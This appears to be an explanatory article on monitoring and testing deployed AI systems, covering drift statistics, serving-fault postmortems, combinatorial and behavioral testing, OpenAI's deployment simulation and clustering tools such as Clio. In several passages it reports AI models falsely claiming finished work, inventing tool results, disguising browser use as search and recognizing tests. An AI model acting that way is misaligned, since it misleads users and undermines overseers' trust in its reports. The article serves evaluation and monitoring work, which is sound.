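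People's requests to chatbots change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. On a measure of overlap where values near 0 mean a large shift, requests from different periods averaged 0.54 and requests from different regions 0.05. The researchers then trained small models on one set of requests and tested them on another. In an average of 73% of comparisons, an automated grader preferred models trained on requests like those in the test over these models. This figure shows how much matching training data helps, not how much accuracy fell or how much a deployed system deteriorates. The effect of time alone could be smaller. In one test with a four-month gap, the older model lost 53% of comparisons and tied 15%.

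### Following performance as labels arrive

Labels let a team follow failures directly. Suppose 2% of replies normally fail and reviewers label 400 random replies a day, so they expect about eight failures. The team could use a control chart, a method that factories adopted a century ago to keep track of defects:

1. Estimate the normal failure rate, p, from a period without known problems. Here it is 2%.
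2. Calculate how much the daily rate varies by chance: σ = √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.7 percentage points.
3. Set a limit at p + 3σ, which is 4.1%.
4. Plot each day's rate and investigate when it passes the limit, which here takes 17 failures.

When nothing is wrong, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 300 days. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the chart usually detects it within a few days. A rise to 3% takes about ten days to detect on average, because the chart uses only one day's data at a time and no single day looks very unusual.

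The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses instead:

1. Choose the smallest rise worth detecting, here from 8 failures a day to 12.
2. Take the midpoint, 10, as the daily allowance.
3. Each day, add the number of failures minus 10 to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it becomes negative: Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 10).
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches 10.

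When the failure rate is normal, the CUSUM total keeps falling back to zero. With 12 failures every day, it grows by two a day and reaches 10 on the fifth day. Real counts fluctuate, but the average wait for an alarm is still about five days, half that of the control chart, and false alarms are about as rare. The control chart is slightly better at detecting a sudden large jump. If the failure rate rises to 6%, the chart detects it on the first day about 95% of the time, compared with about 83% for CUSUM.

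*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats chatbot monitoring as the same trade-off between false alarms and delayed detection. It adds that the change may be in the prompts, the model, the retrieved documents, the tools or the refusal policy. Any of these changes can trigger an alarm on the failure rate, but the alarm doesn't show which one occurred.

Both methods need a fixed idea of normal. Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, works out its own comparison period from the data:

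1. Keep a window of recent labeled outcomes and add each new one to it.
2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁, trying many places for the split, and compare the two averages.
3. Calculate the largest gap that chance could plausibly explain: ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/2m), where n = n₀ + n₁, m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms.
4. If any gap exceeds ε, discard the oldest outcomes and test again.

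ADWIN keeps a window of recent outcomes that grows while performance is stable and shrinks after a change. It drops the older part of the window when the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than a threshold, ε. With 1,000 outcomes in each part and δ, the setting that limits false alarms, at 5%, ε is 0.11. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 75% would therefore shorten the window, but a fall to 85% would not yet do so. Rare failures take far more data to detect. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the basic version needs about 39,000 outcomes in each part, though a refined version that accounts for variance needs fewer. The method therefore suits clicks or completed purchases better than reviewers' labels. A team also has to log every cut, because the worse performance becomes the baseline once ADWIN discards the old outcomes.

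Automated graders can also supplement a small number of human labels when monitoring for changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies the correction used in prediction-powered inference to a running measure of risk. In a test on question answering, combining automated grades with human labels shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate graders gave tighter estimates. The test was fairly easy because the researchers simulated the decline with questions that the monitored model could not answer correctly, and a gradual decline would be harder to detect.

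### Estimating accuracy without labels

Without labels, a team can estimate accuracy from the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence and 400 with 70%. If the model is well calibrated, about 570 of the first group and 280 of the second are right, for an accuracy of 85%. If next month only 300 answers come with 95% confidence and 700 with 70%, the estimate falls to 77.5%.

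The estimate assumes that answers given with 70% confidence are still right 70% of the time. That may hold when familiar kinds of requests become more or less common, but it can fail when new kinds appear, because models are often overconfident on unfamiliar material. If only half of the 700 less certain answers are right, true accuracy is 63.5%, and the estimate is 14 points too high.

*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) estimates accuracy from entropy, which measures how evenly a language model spreads its probability over possible next words. If the model gives two words 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives one 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The researchers trained a small program on two sets of test questions to predict accuracy from entropy, and it also worked on eight other sets in science and mathematics. These questions all had checkable answers, so the result is weaker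 evidence about open-ended advice. The method may be most useful for ranking groups of requests by likely accuracy, so that reviewers can start with the worst. An automated grader could also rank them, but its cost grows with every reply it grades.

Methods that monitor only a model's inputs, replies and confidence cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the model then gives the same replies with the same confidence.

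### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

In the earlier example, phones' share of requests rose from 50% to 70%, which gave a PSI of 0.17. Suppose the assistant understands 97% of requests from phones and 93% from speakers. Then the alarm correctly detected a change in the inputs, but that change raised the assistant's overall accuracy from 95% to 95.8%.

Suppose a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, but its chatbot still tells customers that they have 30. Customers ask about returns as often as before and in the same words, so PSI and MMD stay near zero. The chatbot's confidence doesn't drop either, even though every answer it gives about the deadline is wrong. Reviewers will notice only if somebody has updated their guidelines. Otherwise they will mark the wrong answers as correct, and the control chart will stay flat.

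A team can reduce the number of alarms about harmless changes by monitoring measures more closely tied to the harm it wants to prevent. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, measures broad changes in language, but these can come from new slang as well as new slurs. It therefore separately tracks how often comments mention identity groups, how uncertain the model is, how much toxicity it predicts and the risk of missed toxic comments. These measures narrow down what to check, but the team still needs labels to tell whether moderation has become worse.

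### False alarms from many tests

A monitoring system may test hundreds of inputs every day. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and nothing has changed, 100 tests produce five false alarms a day on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources that report trouble with thresholds or the quality of alerts. Badly chosen thresholds can produce so many alerts that engineers stop taking them seriously.

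The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each has a false-alarm rate of 0.05% instead of 5%, so the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. In the test of request lengths with 200 requests per window, the threshold for D rises from 0.136 to about 0.20, so the 15-point gap no longer counts as a change.

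A team can also wait for a second alarm before responding, which adds only a day's delay. If the days are independent, the probability of two false alarms in a row on the same test is 0.25%. Grouping alerts also helps, because a broken data feed can disturb dozens of inputs at once and engineers need only one alert about the feed. For CUSUM, a team chooses the threshold by the average time between false alarms, which accounts for repeating the test every day but not for running hundreds of charts at once.

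### Faults in serving that look like a worse model

After a real alarm, someone has to find the cause. In the sources Naveed and colleagues reviewed, the most commonly reported difficulty was locating a fault among a system's connected parts. If the alarm concerns a chatbot, users may be asking harder questions, the developer may have changed the model, or the software and hardware that serve it may be at fault. Sending the chatbot the same prompts at regular intervals rules out harder questions as the cause.

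*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), a well-known early attempt to detect such changes, shows how scoring can mislead. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at recognizing prime numbers seemed to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that switched from almost always answering "prime" to almost always answering "not prime" would show the same drop without getting any worse at mathematics. The study also counted code as failing when the newer version wrapped it in formatting marks, even if the code worked. GPT-4's behavior had changed, which could break software that relied on the old format, but the scores did not establish a loss of ability. A later version of the study added numbers that were not prime.

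Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detect changes without scoring. They send a model the single letter "x" several times and record the probabilities it gives to possible first words of the reply. They repeat this later and measure the average difference between the two sets. Because these probabilities vary slightly from request to request, they then shuffle the responses between the two sets many times. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the measured one, something has changed.

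The test can detect a single step of further training, and running it hourly costs about 14 cents a year per model. Asking 100 algebra questions each time, which is closer to the 2023 approach, would cost $332 and was somewhat less reliable at telling altered models from the originals. The team checked 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses software uses to reach a model, every hour for more than four months. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that many tests would give about 227 false alarms a day, so monitoring at this scale needs a much stricter threshold. The team found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints from one provider, Fireworks, over a combined 4.1 years of tracking. The method doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it doesn't show whether the replies got worse.

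Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in serving that made its Claude models seem worse in August and September 2025. The first was a routing error that, from August 5, sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers made the error much more common, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third, in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, could exclude the most probable next word.

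Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults behind the decline also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

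At the start, the overall failure rate would have done little to reveal the fault. If 5% of normal replies and 25% of misrouted ones fail, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate only from 5% to 5.16%, and a random sample of 300 replies contains just two or three misrouted ones. Comparing failure rates by server would make the fault much easier to find. Some users were also affected more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests and a plan to run them continuously on its live systems.

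OpenAI followed a similar approach when users complained that its coding assistant, Codex, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team linked complaints to the hardware that had produced each reply and ran tests on every type of hardware. The team found no single large cause. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and a bug that could switch languages in the middle of a reply affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also connecting more tools, and more sessions ran so long that the model had to summarize the conversation and continue from the summary, which lowered performance. Some of the decline users noticed may therefore have come from changes in how they used the assistant.

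Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces another wave of complaints, in spring 2026, to three changes in the product built around the model rather than the model itself. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding assistant to make it faster. A bug then repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made it forgetful. A new instruction to keep replies short also made the assistant's code worse. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, which helped narrow the search for the cause.

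Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction to be brief, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Drops this small are hard to detect. A team needs about 2,900 independent questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%, although giving both versions the same questions can reduce that number. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find and fix the problems.

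## How systems are tested across diverse scenarios

Broader tests revealed the harm that Anthropic's earlier tests had missed. A random sample of traffic isn't broad enough, because it consists mostly of common requests. If one request in a thousand comes from a Hindi speaker in a car, a random sample of 300 requests will include no such request about three-quarters of the time. Teams therefore also build test sets that deliberately cover varied uses.

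### Listing the dimensions and finding the gaps

The team starts by listing the ways in which requests differ, called dimensions, and the values that each can take. For a voice assistant, the list might look like this:

| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Timer, music, weather, shopping, messages, lights | 6 |
| Language | English, Spanish, Hindi, German, Japanese | 5 |
| Accent | Standard, regional, second-language | 3 |
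| Device | Phone, smart speaker, car | 3 |
| User intent | Ask a question, give a command, correct an earlier request | 3 |
| Length | Short, medium, long | 3 |

Each combination of values is a cell. The team sorts its existing tests into cells and counts them. It may find 900 tests of English on phones, 15 of Hindi on smart speakers and none of Hindi in cars. It then records new requests for the empty cell or notes why it can leave the cell out. Fifteen tests also leave a lot of uncertainty, because even if the assistant passes them all, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate extends to 20%.

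NIST and Virginia Tech are developing tools for this kind of count. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES* illustrates it with self-driving cars, which must cope with rain, fog, animals and road markings. However, no tool can find a gap in a dimension that nobody listed.

To learn which dimensions matter, a team can vary one at a time. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, had simulated customers call voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI to return goods, change flights or sort out a phone plan. These are the percentages of the 114 retail tasks that each agent completed:

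| Calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear American speech | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| With noise | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| With varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| With interruptions and asides | 33 | 57 | 52 |
| With all three | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Varied accents lowered scores by 10 points on average, but by 18 for xAI and only one for Google. A test of one provider would therefore be a poor guide to another. xAI's agent also did better with all three difficulties combined than with accents alone, so the effects are not additive. Part of that gap may be chance, because each figure is based on 114 tasks and has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The accents came from synthetic voices, so results for real speakers may differ. The agents are also out of date. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

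A task counted as complete only if the store's database ended up in the right state. This check matters because one agent told a customer that it had updated a shipping address when it had done nothing. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) points out that several other benchmarks check whether an agent proposes the right action but not whether the action completes the task.

### Why teams test pairs

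The six dimensions in the first table give 6 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,430 cells. At 20 per cell, the team would need 48,600 recordings. Adding four levels of background noise would quadruple that number.

Pairwise testing reduces the work by requiring only that every value of each dimension meets every value of every other dimension at least once. Take three dimensions with two values each. They have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

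| Test | Device | Room | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone | Quiet | Short |
| 2 | Phone | Noisy | Long |
| 3 | Speaker | Quiet | Long |
| 4 | Speaker | Noisy | Short |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. For the voice assistant, the minimum is 30 tests instead of 2,430, because each of the six tasks must be tested in each of the five languages. The reduction grows with the number of dimensions. Twenty dimensions with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but fewer than 200 well-chosen tests cover every pair.

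A covering array is a table of tests that covers every combination of values for any t dimensions. NIST gives its size as roughly proportional to vᵗ log n, for n dimensions with v values each. Extra dimensions therefore add few tests, but covering triples instead of pairs multiplies the number of tests by about v.

The evidence for testing conditions in pairs comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two conditions caused most failures. An example of a two-condition failure is a fault that appears only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. NIST has seen no failure that needed more than six conditions.

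Pairs seem to work less well for AI models. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four small models 1,500 questions about pictures. They degraded the pictures in five ways, such as blur, and the questions' text in five ways, such as typing errors. Each change had four strengths, making 400 combinations per question. Two Qwen models passed every single-change test on 540 and 658 questions, respectively, but failed 29% and 26% of those questions under at least one combination. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when there was only slight blur or only a few confused characters, but answered "Brown" when there were both.

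In these percentages, a question counts as vulnerable if even one of its 400 combinations fails. Fewer than 0.6% of all combinations failed, so someone who sends one blurred picture with one misspelled question will rarely trigger a failure. About 90% of the failures happened again when the researchers reran those combinations.

With 25 combined tests per question, pairwise arrays found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%, and starting with the combinations on which other models had failed found about 80%. Pairwise arrays did worse because a failure often depended on four conditions, the type and strength of each of the two changes. A pairwise set can still fill empty cells with few tests, but a team that has tested earlier models should add the combinations on which those models failed. Building a failure history from scratch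 took more than 300,000 model calls in this study, so it makes sense mainly for teams that test one model after another.

### Three kinds of behavioral test

The team also needs a rule for deciding whether the system passed. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Tongshuang Wu, Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh published CheckList, a method that checks a language model's behavior without looking inside it, as software testers often do with programs. Racharak (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, describes its three kinds of test, which an assistant's timer can illustrate:

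- A minimum functionality test checks one simple ability. When a user says "set a timer for ten minutes", the assistant must set a ten-minute timer. A template can produce hundreds of such requests with different times.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not alter the result. "Could you set a timer for ten minutes, please?" must produce the same timer, and so must the original request in a Scottish accent.
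- A directional expectation test makes a change that should alter the result in a known way. If "ten" becomes "twenty", the timer must run longer.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so a team can run them on live requests without ground truth. CheckList tests showed that commercial language models with good average scores had trouble with negation. But writing the templates takes a lot of work, and *AutoTestForge* (2025) notes that the method has difficulty capturing how abilities interact. An assistant might handle times and negation separately but fail on requests that combine them, such as "don't wake me before seven".

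More recent work automates the rewriting. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 rules of the form "if the input changes like this, the output should change like that". They applied 36 of them in about 560,000 tests of three models, including GPT-4. On average, 18% of the tests broke a rule. In a sample they checked by hand, only 62% of these violations were real faults. Many false alarms came from rewrites that changed the text too much, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile.

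Consistency is also different from correctness. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the test passed, often because the model made a similar mistake both times. A team therefore also needs some tests with known answers. In another 11% of the tests, the original answer was right but the test failed, so the tests could reveal faults that a check of the original answer would miss. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) adds that a failed test of ordinary software points to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's failure may lie somewhere in billions of parameters. The team may have to change the prompt or filter the output rather than fix the fault directly.

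In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created ten versions of each of 541 requests whose instructions a program can check. One request was for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleep. In different versions, the researchers reworded it, added a harmless instruction about paragraph breaks, or changed the length to around 450 words. GPT-5 followed the instructions in 95.9% of the original requests, but it passed all ten versions for only about 78% of them, a relative drop of 18.3%.

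The drop looks alarming partly because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If the model had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5's failures were therefore probably concentrated on certain requests, and a team could look for what those requests have in common.

A program can check a timer or a word count, but evaluating open-ended advice takes judgment. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends using an automated grader as only one check, alongside fixed rules, reference answers, human decisions and repeated runs.

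### Replaying real conversations before release

Designed tests, like other hand-picked samples, don't show how often users will meet a failure. OpenAI has tried to estimate this in advance with a method called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
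2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior.
4. Use automated graders to count each known kind, and treat its rate as a forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same graders to live traffic and compare the rates with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed identifying information. The sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

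The researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. Eleven concerned content such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine included inventing the results of tools, claiming to have finished work that was not done, and reasoning about being in a test. GPT-5 did all the grading before and after release. If it overlooks a kind of failure, that failure is missing from both the forecast and the result, so the two can agree even though both are too low.

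The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The usual tests covered nine categories over three changes of model, or 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these large changes (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the usual tests. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the tests predicted no change. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation's lead was smaller, with 20 correct directions against 16 for the usual tests.

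The forecast rates were also often close to the actual rates. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is like predicting 15 cases per 100,000 replies when 10 occur.

However, the simulation did only about as well as a much simpler forecast the researchers compared it with, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three.

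In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in eight. That is where a forecast is most useful, but nobody knows before release which categories these will be. The following rates per 100,000 replies show how uneven the forecasts were:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
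| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in false statements about tools almost exactly. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The live rate was 21 times the forecast, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

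The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best evidence about the method, because the researchers made the others after the fact. They registered one set before the March 2026 release. In April they improved the simulation and registered a second set before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected some errors in the comparison figures. The first set did no better against the assumption of unchanged rates (p = 0.64), so the revisions don't explain the lack of an overall gain.

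### Why some forecasts failed

A forecast can go wrong because users start different conversations with the new model, or because the replay differs from live use. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to the openings of its own live conversations. The model and the openings matched live use, so a large remaining difference suggested that the replay was the cause. Most of the biggest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

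Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was running the replays through different software from live traffic, and they have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because when a model searches the web or edits a file, its next step depends on what comes back, and the website or file may have changed by the time of the replay. A coding agent can make hundreds of such calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is supposed to prevent.

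The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitating model received the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. When the imitating model worked without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of the material, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 both imitated the tools and judged the result, so it might have missed flaws that a person or a different model would notice.

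### Whether models recognize the test

OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced some alignment test results. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labeled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of cases from six groups of traditional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the traditional tests recognizable.

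A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it while answering, so the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of live replies, 0.007% of replayed ones and 27% of replies in tests for scheming (where a model secretly works against its developers). These results suggest that replayed conversations are much less likely than traditional tests to change a model's behavior by looking artificial.

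Replays do little to fill the empty cells of a test grid, because they contain each kind of request only as often as users send it. If Hindi requests in cars make up one conversation in 10,000, 200,000 replays will contain about 20. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and still uses adversarial tests for rare but severe failures. The simulation also stops after one reply, so developers still need an A/B test to learn how users respond to the new model.

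### A version with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average forecast from these conversations was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

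Most of the public conversations are short, and 3% contain only a greeting. Forecasts were much worse for six categories that often involve tools or long tasks, such as false claims about finished work. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader only slightly increased the average error on misalignment categories, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

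Anyone can use WildChat, so it can also be used to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to look for misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and dangerous behavior. They also warn that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's older o3 barely changed the ranking, but a grader from another developer would be a better check.

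## How rare failures are found in live use

Failures that no test covered first appear in live traffic, where reading at random is a slow way to find them. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a random sample of n replies contains none with probability 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this probability has to fall to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

To have about a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, reviewers need a random sample of roughly three divided by the failure rate. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 replies. One that occurs once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000. A reviewer who reads one reply a minute would need 500 hours to read that many, and would find three failures on average.

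Yet a system that gives 100,000 replies a day produces ten of these failures daily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can make improbable events certain to happen eventually. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) improve on random sampling in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method has a model begin many answers and repeatedly shifts effort to the unfinished ones that seem closest to a failure. This helps estimate how often a known kind of failure occurs. To discover unknown kinds, reviewers need a way to pick out suspicious conversations from live traffic.

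### Complaints and corrections

Users' reactions are the easiest place to start looking for rare failures. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector that treats thumbs-down ratings, tool errors and abruptly abandoned sessions as explicit signs of dissatisfaction. It also searches the text for implicit signs, such as rephrased questions, frustrated language and sudden changes of topic. Explicit signs have a weight of 1, and implicit ones 0.8 or 0.5. The detector multiplies each weight by its confidence that the sign is present, and the largest product becomes the session's score. Sessions that score at least 0.7, or contain an explicit sign, go on to a search for the cause. For example, a sign with a weight of 0.8 and 90% confidence gives a score of 0.72, which is enough. Any number of signs with a weight of 0.5 would not be enough alone, because their products aren't added together.

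Many failures produce no complaint. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It marked 63% of them as containing a failure. Users gave no overt sign of trouble in 79% of the failures, and only 12% were clearly visible. The main check on these labels was agreement with a second model. Most of the conversations also contained only one user message, so users had little chance to complain. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Newer models failed much less often on 2,000 of the same requests. Their failures were also mostly invisible, but no user saw those replies, so nobody could have complained.

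In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users often abandoned an unsatisfactory chat because they didn't know that they could give feedback.

Dissatisfaction is hard to recognize even when users keep writing. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which people had marked the replies that disappointed them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a reply. The best classifiers reached an average precision of about 33%, compared with 17.8% for random flagging. This means that about a third of the messages they flagged, averaged over stricter and looser settings, came from dissatisfied users. A classifier that read only the chatbot's reply, and not the user's reaction, reached 32%.

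### Low confidence and unusual messages

Searching for low confidence doesn't depend on users' reactions. The team computes the model's uncertainty at each step, ranks the conversations and reads the most uncertain ones. Averaging across steps can hide a single very uncertain step. If an agent's uncertainty is 0.1 at 99 steps and 0.9 at one, the average is only 0.108. *TRACER* (2026) reports that agents' failures tend to follow a few sharp spikes in uncertainty, so the maximum is a better guide than the average. This search misses confident errors, such as when a chatbot confidently states an outdated return deadline.

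To find unusual messages, a team can convert texts into embeddings and look for isolated ones. One method, the local outlier factor, compares how closely other texts surround a message with how closely they surround its neighbors. Saito and colleagues found that this method barely beat chance on single messages, with an average precision of 20%. When they gave it each message together with the user's previous one, average precision rose to 33%. For example, one dissatisfied user asked for an Instagram bio and then wrote only "SHORTER", and the change in style is more revealing than the word alone. But unusual messages are often harmless, and a system can also fail on an ordinary request.

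### Disagreement between models

A team can give the same input to two models and have people check the cases where the answers differ. *EviSearch* (2026) does this with agents that extract results from clinical trials into a table. The review queue contained 15.6% of the table's cells and 40% of its errors, and 27% of the queued cells were wrong. Reviewing the queue raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of random cells raised it to 93.0%.

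The other 60% of errors never reached the queue. Many were in cells that both agents had left empty, so the agents agreed. Adding these cells to the review raised accuracy to 98.0%, but people then had to check 63.4% of the table. Reviewing disagreements is therefore an efficient way to find errors at first, but it does little to catch mistakes that the models share.

### Clustering conversations

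These three searches return individual conversations, and a reviewer may not notice that 50 of them have the same cause. Clustering groups similar conversations first. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this without having people read the conversations:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
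2. A second model turns each answer into an embedding.
3. A method called k-means places a chosen number of centers among the embeddings, assigns each answer to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. The system drops clusters with too few users or conversations.
5. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and another check removes clusters that still contain private information.
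6. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

Clio correctly categorized 94% of nearly 20,000 synthetic chats with known topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic used Clio to look for errors in its own safety filters. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that the filters had flagged. The two mostly rose and fell together (r = 0.71), so the exceptions pointed to possible errors in the filters. The filters wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because the comparison assumes Claude's ratings are correct, it can't reveal harms that both Claude and the filters overlooked.

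Clio protects privacy through several precautions, but they carry no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that a local copy of Clio could leak private details from synthetic medical chats. Google's system, introduced in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), offers differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one conversation can hardly change the probability of any result. It does this by adding random noise to the statistics behind each summary, including keyword counts. *SHIP* (2026) calls the system a differentially private version of Clio.

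Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images. Their privacy setting, ε ≤ 0.04, limits the change in probability to about 4% (a factor of e^0.04). They measured 21 features of the conversations, such as requests to change the background, but none recorded whether the image was wrong. The closest was how often users discarded an image and repeated nearly the same prompt. Reviewers could use this measure to find clusters where the system does badly.

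### What clusters hide

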